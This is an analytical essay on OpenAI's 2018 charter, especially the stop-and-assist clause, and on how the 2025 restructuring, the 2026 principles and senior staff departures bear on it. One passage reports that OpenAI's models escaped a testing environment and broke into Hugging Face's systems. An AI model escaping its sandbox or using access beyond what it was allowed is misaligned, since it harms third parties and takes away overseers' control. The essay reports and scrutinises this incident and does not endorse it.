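# OpenAI's charter and what the departure of its senior staff says about it

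## OpenAI, its nonprofit and the text of the 2018 charter

The OpenAI Charter is a roughly four-hundred-word statement of principles that the artificial intelligence developer OpenAI, then a nonprofit, published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI declared that its first duty was to humanity and promised that under certain conditions it would stop competing with a rival and help that rival instead. Senior staff have left OpenAI in waves since 2020, some of them to found or join its competitor Anthropic. Observers disagree about whether the departures show the company moving away from the charter, keeping to it, or neither. The answer depends a good deal on the promise in question, because some are specific and others commit OpenAI to very little.

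### A nonprofit that needed capital

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit on 8 December 2015. Three days later Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, introduced it publicly, with Sam Altman (now chief executive) and Elon Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) announced that donors had committed $1 billion. They eventually gave $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's later restructuring.

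The founders gave several reasons for choosing a nonprofit. In the announcement they argued that researchers free of financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. They added that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, the world would want a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Altman put it more bluntly in 2017: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In a 2015 message, which the open letter reproduces, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He sketched a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world while paying its staff like a startup. The wish to develop AI first was therefore present from the beginning, along with the wish to keep it out of private hands.

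The signatories picked these quotations to argue a case, but OpenAI's own account differs little on this point. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company says its founders thought a public charity was the most effective vehicle for their mission.

Donations could not pay for the computing power that the founders came to think they needed. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had in 2018, according to figures in the same letter. In March 2019 Brockman and Sutskever therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) explained that the company would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything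 above it went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the charter came first, even if they lost money as a result.

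OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and is now one of the leading AI developers. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company when this structure took effect, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest.

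In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a rival developer that makes the Claude models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) traces both companies' unusual corporate structures to concerns about AI safety.

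### Mission, charter and certificate

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its charter, OpenAI states how it means to pursue that mission. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, on file with the state of Delaware, is the legal document that fixes its purposes. Lawyers often call a certificate of incorporation a "charter" too, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI uses the word in both senses.

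OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation does not mention AGI. OpenAI attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator. The certificate's stated purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology and to make that technology open source "when applicable". It also says that OpenAI is not "organized for the private gain of any person". OpenAI later added the mission sentence to the certificate, and *Not for Private Gain* quotes it from there.

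The wording of the mission has also changed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the nonprofit's annual tax filings. The early filings mention helping the world build "safe AI technology", and those for 2022 and 2023 describe AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 has only the mission sentence, with no mention of safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, takes this as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. He warns that the public will find it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when their mission leaves it out.

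The accountability worry seems right. The new wording is weaker evidence of a change of heart, because it matches the mission sentence in the charter. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, dates the charter's publication to April 2018 and found the text unchanged since at least March 2019. The mission sentence never mentioned safety, which appears in the next sentence and in the principles below it, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its own words on safety has to use the charter.

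### What counts as AGI, and who has to build it

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A superb programming system that needed constant supervision would not qualify, because it would not be highly autonomous. Nor would a system that merely equalled human workers, since it must "outperform" them, or one that could do everything a law firm does but nothing else, since that is not "most" work. The definition is based on economic performance, so a system could qualify without being conscious or thinking as people do.

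However, the definition is too vague to support a promise that depends on it. OpenAI does not specify whether physical labour counts, whether "most" is measured by hours, wages or number of occupations, or who decides. This mattered in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once AGI arrived. Willison traces the contract's revisions. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on in December 2024, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 the companies agreed to have a panel of independent experts verify AGI, and in April 2026, on Willison's reading, they dropped the clause. None of these tests became part of the charter.

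After defining AGI, OpenAI says it will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will "also consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in doing so. This makes building AGI a means of fulfilling the mission. Brockman has said this more plainly: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes from this that the mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete.

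The sentence describes what success would look like but doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything in particular, so no single act would break it. OpenAI's leaders could still contradict it, for instance by treating a rival's success as a failure of the mission however well the rival behaved. The literal wording also requires OpenAI's own work to have helped, so a rival that built safe AGI without any help from OpenAI would not fulfil OpenAI's mission.

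### Broadly distributed benefits

In the first of the charter's four principles, OpenAI commits to using whatever influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all. That commitment takes effect only once AGI exists, but OpenAI also makes one that already applies, to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the obligation of a trustee or director to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. OpenAI expects to need substantial resources, and promises to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

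These commitments are firm but qualified. "Unduly" allows some concentration of power, and OpenAI promises only to minimise conflicts of interest, not to rule them out. Raising billions of dollars doesn't break the principle, since the drafters foresaw the need. OpenAI would break it by selling a system to a buyer it had good reason to think would use the system to seize or entrench power. It would also break the principle by letting the financial stakes of directors or investors decide a question against the public interest, though an outsider would struggle to detect that because it depends on motive.

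### Long-term safety and the stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI also commits to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to driving the adoption of that research across the field. It doesn't specify a budget, team or share of effort for this work. Closing a safety team therefore doesn't breach the commitment if the same work continues elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI would breach it by developing more capable systems without doing the safety research it considers necessary.

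In the stop-and-assist clause, which comes next, OpenAI says it worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for adequate precautions. It therefore makes a promise with four conditions: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

The project must be value-aligned. OpenAI does not list the values, but the natural reading is that they are those of its own mission. That would include a project whose backers want AGI to benefit everyone and exclude one that serves a single company or state. The project must also be safety-conscious, which is a separate condition because people with generous aims can be careless engineers. Taken literally, it is easy to meet, because "conscious" describes an attitude, and a project with a patchy safety record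 could still have that attitude. OpenAI does not appoint an outside judge for either condition.

The project must be close to AGI. As an example, OpenAI writes that a typical trigger "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A forecaster who gave a rival a 45 percent chance of building AGI within two years and an 80 percent chance within three would have to conclude that this condition had not been met. Somebody also has to estimate the probability, which is difficult because the definition of AGI is vague.

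Finally, the project must be on course to build AGI before OpenAI does. This condition is clear enough when a rival is plainly ahead, but less so if OpenAI and the rival each have a 60 percent chance of succeeding within two years. On one reading, the rival is close enough for the clause to apply. On another, the clause doesn't apply because neither is ahead, even though competition is fiercest and the temptation to skip precautions greatest when projects are level. When OpenAI itself leads, the clause places no limit on it.

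The charter is also rather vague about what OpenAI would then have to do. To "stop competing" could mean halting the training of its most capable models, or withdrawing products as well, and OpenAI leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist. When Brockman and Sutskever restated the clause in 2019, they wrote of being willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors received less or nothing. Their version is more explicit about money than the charter, but "willing" is weaker than the charter's "commit".

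Despite these gaps, the clause is the most definite promise in the charter, because it names an act against OpenAI's commercial interest and the situation in which OpenAI must perform it. OpenAI would break the promise if it concluded that a rival met the conditions and kept competing. It could also evade the promise without visibly breaking it, by never assessing whether a rival met them. In September 2026, Not for Private Gain (2026) called on OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the commitment and to describe what it has done to prepare to carry it out.

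### Technical leadership and the race

The third principle states that OpenAI must have systems "on the cutting edge" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. But it commits OpenAI only to "strive to lead" in areas directly aligned with its mission and expertise. OpenAI can be on the cutting edge without being first, and it would be hard to break a promise to strive without giving up. OpenAI would depart from the principle if it fell far behind, or if it put most of its effort into leading in fields unrelated to the mission. The charter does not rule out commercial products, although Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2019 that OpenAI could do the most good at that time by working only on new technology and not on products.

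This principle is in tension with the one before it. To stay at the cutting edge, a developer has to match the pace of its fastest competitor, and each advance it makes gives the competitor a reason to hurry. This is how the kind of race OpenAI feared in 2018 starts. OpenAI does not rank the four principles, but the wording hints at an order, since it treats leadership as a means to being effective and calls the duty to humanity "primary". Not for Private Gain relies on those hints to argue that building AGI must always give way to the mission. OpenAI's 2025 letter instead quotes the cutting-edge sentence to argue that, without more capital, it would lose out to richer companies with no charitable purpose.

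Both uses fit the text. OpenAI settled the conflict in advance only in the stop-and-assist clause, and only for when it is behind another project.

By 2026 the race was under way. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) attributes a race-like dynamic toward ever more powerful models to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. Such an agreement would restrain every laboratory, including the leader, which the stop-and-assist clause cannot do.

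### Cooperative orientation

The charter's last principle is that OpenAI will "actively cooperate" with other research and policy institutions and provide public goods that help society on the way to AGI. In 2018 this included publishing most of its AI research. OpenAI expected that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would matter more.

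Publishing fewer papers therefore does not breach the charter. Secrecy to protect a commercial lead could, since OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons for publishing less. But a company can easily cite safety to justify secrecy that also helps its business. The clearest violation would be withholding a safety finding that other developers needed.

The charter was already a retreat from the openness OpenAI promised in 2015, when its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Even then they hedged a little. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted the same day, reproduces the announcement with the wording that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", while the version now on OpenAI's website ends the phrase at "as possible". Critics will judge OpenAI's openness more harshly if they measure it against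 the founding announcement rather than the charter.

### What "toward" and "away" mean

The charter's 2018 text is the fair baseline for judging whether OpenAI has moved. A company can move a long way from a principle without breaching it. The table gives examples of conduct that would count as movement in each direction.

| Part of the charter | Toward | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | Wider access to AI and its gains; stricter rules on conflicts of interest; turning down customers who would use AI to concentrate power | Control or profit passing into fewer hands; looser conflict rules; deals that help one group dominate others |
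| Long-term safety | Safety research growing at least as fast as work on capabilities; holding back a release until precautions are ready | Safety research shrinking relative to capabilities; releases that outrun OpenAI's own precautions |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Naming who would assess a rival and by what test; discussing terms with rivals in advance | Disowning or narrowing the clause; treating first place as the goal |
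| Technical leadership | Staying at the cutting edge in work that serves the mission | Falling well behind; leading mainly where the mission is not at stake |
| Cooperative orientation | Sharing safety, policy and standards research; joint work with rivals and governments | Withholding safety findings; secrecy for commercial reasons |

The same act can belong in two columns of the table. A faster training schedule, for example, may move OpenAI toward technical leadership and away from long-term safety. A claim that the company has departed from its charter is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which principle. Staff turnover is not in the table because OpenAI promised nothing about it. A resignation is relevant to the charter only as evidence of conduct that is in the table, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the person who left could observe.

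## What force the charter has today

OpenAI's charter is a policy on the company's website, and publishing a policy does not by itself give anyone the right to enforce it. The charter uses legal language when it describes a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, but AI companies make such statements freely. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes it beside similar statements from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's enforceable duties to the public come from its nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and from the terms it agreed with two state attorneys general in October 2025. Most of the charter's legal force depends on a brief mention in those terms.

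### Who can enforce the nonprofit's purpose

A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors, as an ordinary company does, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous to go to court, so American states leave enforcement largely to their attorneys general. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents them because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California's also supervises the nonprofit because it operates and holds charitable assets there.

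Both officials can hold the nonprofit's directors to the purpose stated in its certificate. The original certificate "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to safe AI research, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* points out. In its April 2025 open letter, Not for Private Gain argued that under Delaware law a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose is not binding, even if disinterested directors approved it.

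An attorney general's power to enforce the charity's purpose is strong against a sale of the charity's assets or a transfer of control. It is much less useful against everyday decisions, because a court would struggle to decide whether one product launch helps AGI benefit all of humanity. The charter is more specific than that purpose, so it matters whether an attorney general can enforce the charter too.

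Before 2025, the charter's main legal support was the agreement investors and employees had signed to put the charter first. As OpenAI described it, the agreement protected the company if it put the charter ahead of investors' returns. It gave the public no way to make the company do so.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Gioino reports that investors had recently put in $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October.

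Not for Private Gain was among the plan's most persistent opponents. Its later reports are mainly the work of Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They are campaigners, but they go through OpenAI's commitments one by one and acknowledge where the company has complied.

In May 2025, after prompting from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Not for Private Gain replied that this was not enough, because the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate of incorporation gave them one. On 27 October Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the next day Jennings announced that she would not object to the restructuring. By the coalition's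 count, Jennings and Bonta had obtained 20 concessions.

The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N shares in OpenAI Group, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI says the Foundation can also replace them "at any time", but its account omits other shareholders' power to remove directors. According to Not for Private Gain, which cites the Group's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation would still choose the replacements.

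The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, amend its governance guidelines, sell itself or create new shares that carry a vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. Its earlier stake was reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profits above the investors' caps. The Foundation therefore gained a large and fairly predictable holding but lost its claim to the extraordinary profits that AGI might bring. Not for Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 diluted the stake to about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion.

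The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold. A tenfold rise from the valuation at closing would make the company worth about $5 trillion. The coalition worries that the warrant rewards speed when the public needs caution. But OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of fifteen years, so the Foundation would receive nothing if the price rose quickly and then collapsed. The warrant still gives the Foundation, the charity that oversees the company, another financial reason to want it to grow.

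The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under the memorandum, OpenAI must also give the committee a contractual right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security. In these matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This partly answers the coalition's objection of May 2025, but on other matters, such as lobbying, directors can weigh profit against the mission.

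Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring and appointed Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

The Foundation lost its exclusive power to govern AGI, which had been central to the original design. In 2023 Altman told Congress that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Now the Group can sell AGI like any other product, subject to the safety committee's approval and the Foundation's power over directors.

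### What the agreements did with the charter

Delaware and California describe the charter in slightly different terms. The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI Group's mission will include "using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'" to carry it out. In the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI undertakes that the Group "will publish" the charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". (PBC stands for public benefit corporation.)

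Under the California wording, taking the charter down would clearly be a breach. It would be harder to prove a breach if OpenAI left the charter up and ignored it. Bonta's successors could argue that "will use" is a promise. OpenAI could answer that it only agreed to publish the charter, and that the rest of the sentence describes the document. Delaware's wording favours reading it as a promise. An attorney in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got", a remark that Not for Private Gain quotes from the Financial Times.

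California's agreement also identifies the charter by its web address and does not attach a copy. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of the Group's mission or a loss of its own Class N rights, but this requirement does not mention changes to the charter. Delaware's terms require advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include rewriting the charter. If OpenAI quietly edited the stop-and-assist clause, the attorneys general would have a good argument that it had violated the spirit of the deal, but a weaker argument that it had violated the actual terms.

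The clause would be much stronger in the Group's certificate of incorporation, which binds the directors, but according to Not for Private Gain, it is not there. The coalition still counts the clause as preserved because OpenAI recommitted to the charter as part of the deal.

The charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and start helping it could be enforced indirectly. The charter presents this promise as a safety measure, so deciding whether to stop competing looks like a safety decision. If it is one, the directors are not allowed to consider what stopping would cost shareholders. OpenAI could reply that the decision is about business strategy. It has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which view it takes. Even if the decision does count as a safety decision, California's agreement covers only half of the promise, because the committee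 can halt a release but has no stated power to make the company help a rival.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Its terms apply only to the parties, so a rival laboratory, former employee or member of the public who thought OpenAI was ignoring the clause could not sue under the agreement, but could complain to an attorney general.

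### The 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the charter, so it neither replaces nor reaffirms it. The table compares the two documents.

| The 2018 charter | The 2026 principles |
|---|---|
| The mission, with a definition of AGI | The same mission, without a definition |
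| The mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe AGI | Absent |
| Use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all; avoid enabling harm or undue concentration of power | Resist the consolidation of power; leave key decisions to democratic processes and not only to AI laboratories; minimise harm |
| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | Absent |
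| Do the research that makes AGI safe and promote its adoption | Build safe systems, continue alignment research and help society defend itself against new risks |
| Stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI first | Absent; OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with others before going further |
| Be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities | No such requirement; advance capabilities "carefully" and build huge amounts of infrastructure |
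| Cooperate with other institutions; share safety, policy and standards research | Work with companies, governments and society on new risks; nothing on sharing research |
| Absent | Give users wide latitude, build products and make AI cheap |
| The charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | The principles may change, and OpenAI will say when, how and why |

In some respects the new document is more demanding than the charter. The charter does not specify who should make the important decisions about AI, whereas Altman now writes that laboratories should not make them alone. But the new principles omit the charter's commitments that would require OpenAI to give up the most: the stop-and-assist clause, the duty to minimise conflicts of interest, and the admission that someone else's success could fulfil the mission.

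The closest match to the clause is a sentence under "resilience". Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" until they have sufficiently solved serious safety problems, "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the charter in one way, because it could apply when OpenAI is ahead. But it is much weaker, because Altman expects such periods without promising them, names no condition that would start one, and does not say that OpenAI would give up its own project to help another.

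In September 2026, Not for Private Gain found the charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, and marked the company as compliant with its duty to publish it. However, OpenAI has written a new set of principles without the clause and now refers to those instead. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced its public policy agenda by saying that the five principles guide its work. The charter page still says that the charter "describes the principles we use".

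OpenAI therefore has two documents meant to serve the same role. Only the older one, the charter, appears in its agreements with the attorneys general, so the new principles cannot release OpenAI from any commitment. They are better evidence of what its leaders have in mind. Altman promised to be transparent when OpenAI's operating principles change, and he could start by explaining why the clause is missing.

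Later statements point toward coordination among all laboratories rather than one laboratory standing aside. In their 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki supported an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also wrote that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In the charter, OpenAI had feared that competition near AGI would leave no time for precautions. Competition could have both effects, but a company that regards it as a safeguard can easily justify continuing to compete.

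### The mission in the tax filings

The mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filings has changed more often than the charter. The best-known change is the removal of "safely" in the filing for 2024, but Gioino's comparison of the filings shows two others that are at least as important.

In its filing for 2021, OpenAI replaced its early aim of helping the world build safe AI with the aim of building general-purpose AI and deploying it responsibly itself. That wording fits a company with products to sell, but it is in tension with the charter, which treats building AGI as only a means. In the 2024 filing, OpenAI dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been in every filing since 2016. It also dropped the aim of distributing AI's benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

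OpenAI's explanation is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", which is fairly persuasive for safety. The short mission sentence was already in the nonprofit's certificate when Not for Private Gain quoted it in April 2025, six months before the restructuring closed. The 2024 filing brought the tax form into line with that legal purpose. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published a year after the restructuring, nevertheless says that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the deal. Jennings's office describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI, which suggests that it would reject an argument that safety is no longer part of the mission.

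The explanation works less well for the phrase about financial return. OpenAI had taken on investors whose money depended on a restructuring, and the phrase no longer described the company. Dropping it was honest, but it also reflected a real change in OpenAI.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, OpenAI's former co-chair, sued Altman and the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. In May 2026 a jury rejected the $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and OpenAI's 2025 restructuring remained in place.

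The verdict is weak evidence of whether OpenAI has kept its founding promises. A plaintiff can lose for many reasons unrelated to whether the defendant kept its promises, and Musk was suing on his own claims, not enforcing the charter for the public. The attorneys general keep their own powers. California had declined to join the case, and in June 2025 its lawyers refused to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). The state's memorandum with OpenAI also says that its terms do not settle anyone's rights in other litigation.

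Four weeks after the verdict, a judge dismissed a trade secret suit that Musk's AI company, xAI, had brought against OpenAI (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). That case has no bearing on the charter.

For an outsider, the most useful product of the May trial was testimony under oath about how the Foundation uses its powers.

### Whether the Foundation's control is real

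Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" when the restructuring closed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Kolter's testimony is some evidence that the safety committee has some influence. He said that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and the lack of resistance could mean either that the company respects the committee or that the committee asks for little.

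The critics' more serious argument is that the people who hold the powers have conflicts of interest. Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board also sit on the Group's board, so they would be voting on their own seats if the Foundation tried to dismiss the Group's directors. Several also have business interests that depend on OpenAI. Not for Private Gain found that six of the ten directors who served before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had personal stakes in Cerebras. None of this proves that a director put private gain first, but these are the kinds of conflicts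 of interest that the charter promised to minimise.

The Foundation also seems short of people. Its safety committee consists of part-time directors, and Not for Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But under the agreements, the Foundation is responsible for making sure that the Group does so.

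In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier warning signs, but OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

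OpenAI rejects the charge that the nonprofit's control is nominal. It says the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the business, and that the new structure keeps "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". It defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together.

That is a reasonable argument for efficiency, since two hostile boards could paralyse a company. But it does not help when the mission and commercial success conflict, which is the situation the Foundation exists for. "Illusory" is too strong for a body that can block a release and has delayed some. However, the Foundation relies mostly on the company's own directors to restrain the company, and it has published too little for anyone to judge how often they do. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its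 progress toward the mission, and had not published the first by September 2026.

### What a share offering would change

OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC 10 News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its finance chief has told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. Sacra, a private-company research firm, says Altman has since ruled out 2026, citing AI safety.

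A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, which rests on the Class N shares, not the size of its stake. But dilution would weaken that control. Suppose votes match shareholdings and the Foundation opposes removing a director. When it held 26 percent, removal would have required the support of about 90 percent of the other shares. At 22 percent the figure is about 86 percent, and at 15 percent it would be about 78 percent. Shareholders would still be far from taking over the board, but a director who regularly put the mission ahead of the share price would have more reason to worry about being removed.

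A stock market listing could favour the mission in some ways. A prospectus would probably have to describe the Foundation's rights, including contracts that OpenAI has kept private. More shareholders could also sue. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its stated purpose against their financial interests, but they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, or about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Once a company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. A small fund that cared about safety could then sue, but so could one that thought OpenAI was neglecting profits.

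Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a public listing. Under the California agreement, the company cannot remove the Class N powers without the Foundation's consent and three weeks' notice to the attorney general. The Foundation's board would have to give that consent, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

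## The view that the departures show OpenAI leaving its charter

The directors who would have to enforce the charter have said little about how they use their powers. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's conduct comes instead from people who have quit, and critics who think the company has left its charter behind rely on them heavily. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The people who left had seen OpenAI's conduct from inside.
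2. Many of them had the job of carrying out the charter's safety aims.
3. Many gave the company's direction as a reason for leaving.
4. Some put their own money at risk to say so.
5. Their departures are therefore good evidence that OpenAI has moved away from the charter.

Each of the first four claims is true of at least one person who left, but few of those who left fit all four. Ilya Sutskever knew as much as anyone, but he praised OpenAI when he left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was ready to lose the most money, said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. The argument is strongest where documents or other witnesses support a particular person's account.

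### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and set the direction of its research together with Sutskever. He left in December 2020. OpenAI (2020) announced that he and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman said he looked forward to collaborating with them, and Amodei told the staff, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity." OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that some researchers didn't care for products.

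In 2021 Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. His later explanations were harsher. Fortune (2023) reported that he had wanted to build a more trusted model. He has since said that the disagreement was not technical. According to the AI news site The Decoder, he objected that a few people at the top decided on governance, safety studies and releases, and he no longer believed they were sincere. He told an interviewer in June 2026 that there was no point arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

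By then Amodei was running OpenAI's closest rival, which gave him a motive to think badly of his old employer, but his distrust predates the rivalry. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, they drew on internal memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei had taken while he worked at OpenAI. In those notes he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The notes give only Amodei's side of the dispute.

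Amodei's notes also concern the stop-and-assist clause, which he had argued should be in the charter. Upholding it was his main safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's 2019 investment. As the deal closed, he discovered that OpenAI had given Microsoft a veto over any merger under the clause. That year, Brockman and Sutskever were publicly saying that OpenAI would be willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation.

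If Amodei's account is right, the veto is the most direct evidence in this history that OpenAI weakened a specific promise in the charter. OpenAI could still have kept the promise if it stopped competing on its own and helped a rival without merging. But the promise is meant to override commercial interests, and the veto gave OpenAI's largest commercial partner a say in how it was carried out.

Paul Christiano's return complicates the critics' view. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In September 2026 he came back as a director of the OpenAI Foundation and a member of its safety committee. His return suggests he didn't think OpenAI was beyond repair, though he may have accepted because he thought it needed repair. In the Foundation's announcement, he called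 alignment a difficult unsolved problem and said that rapid progress had made the committee's job harder.

### Altman's dismissal in 2023

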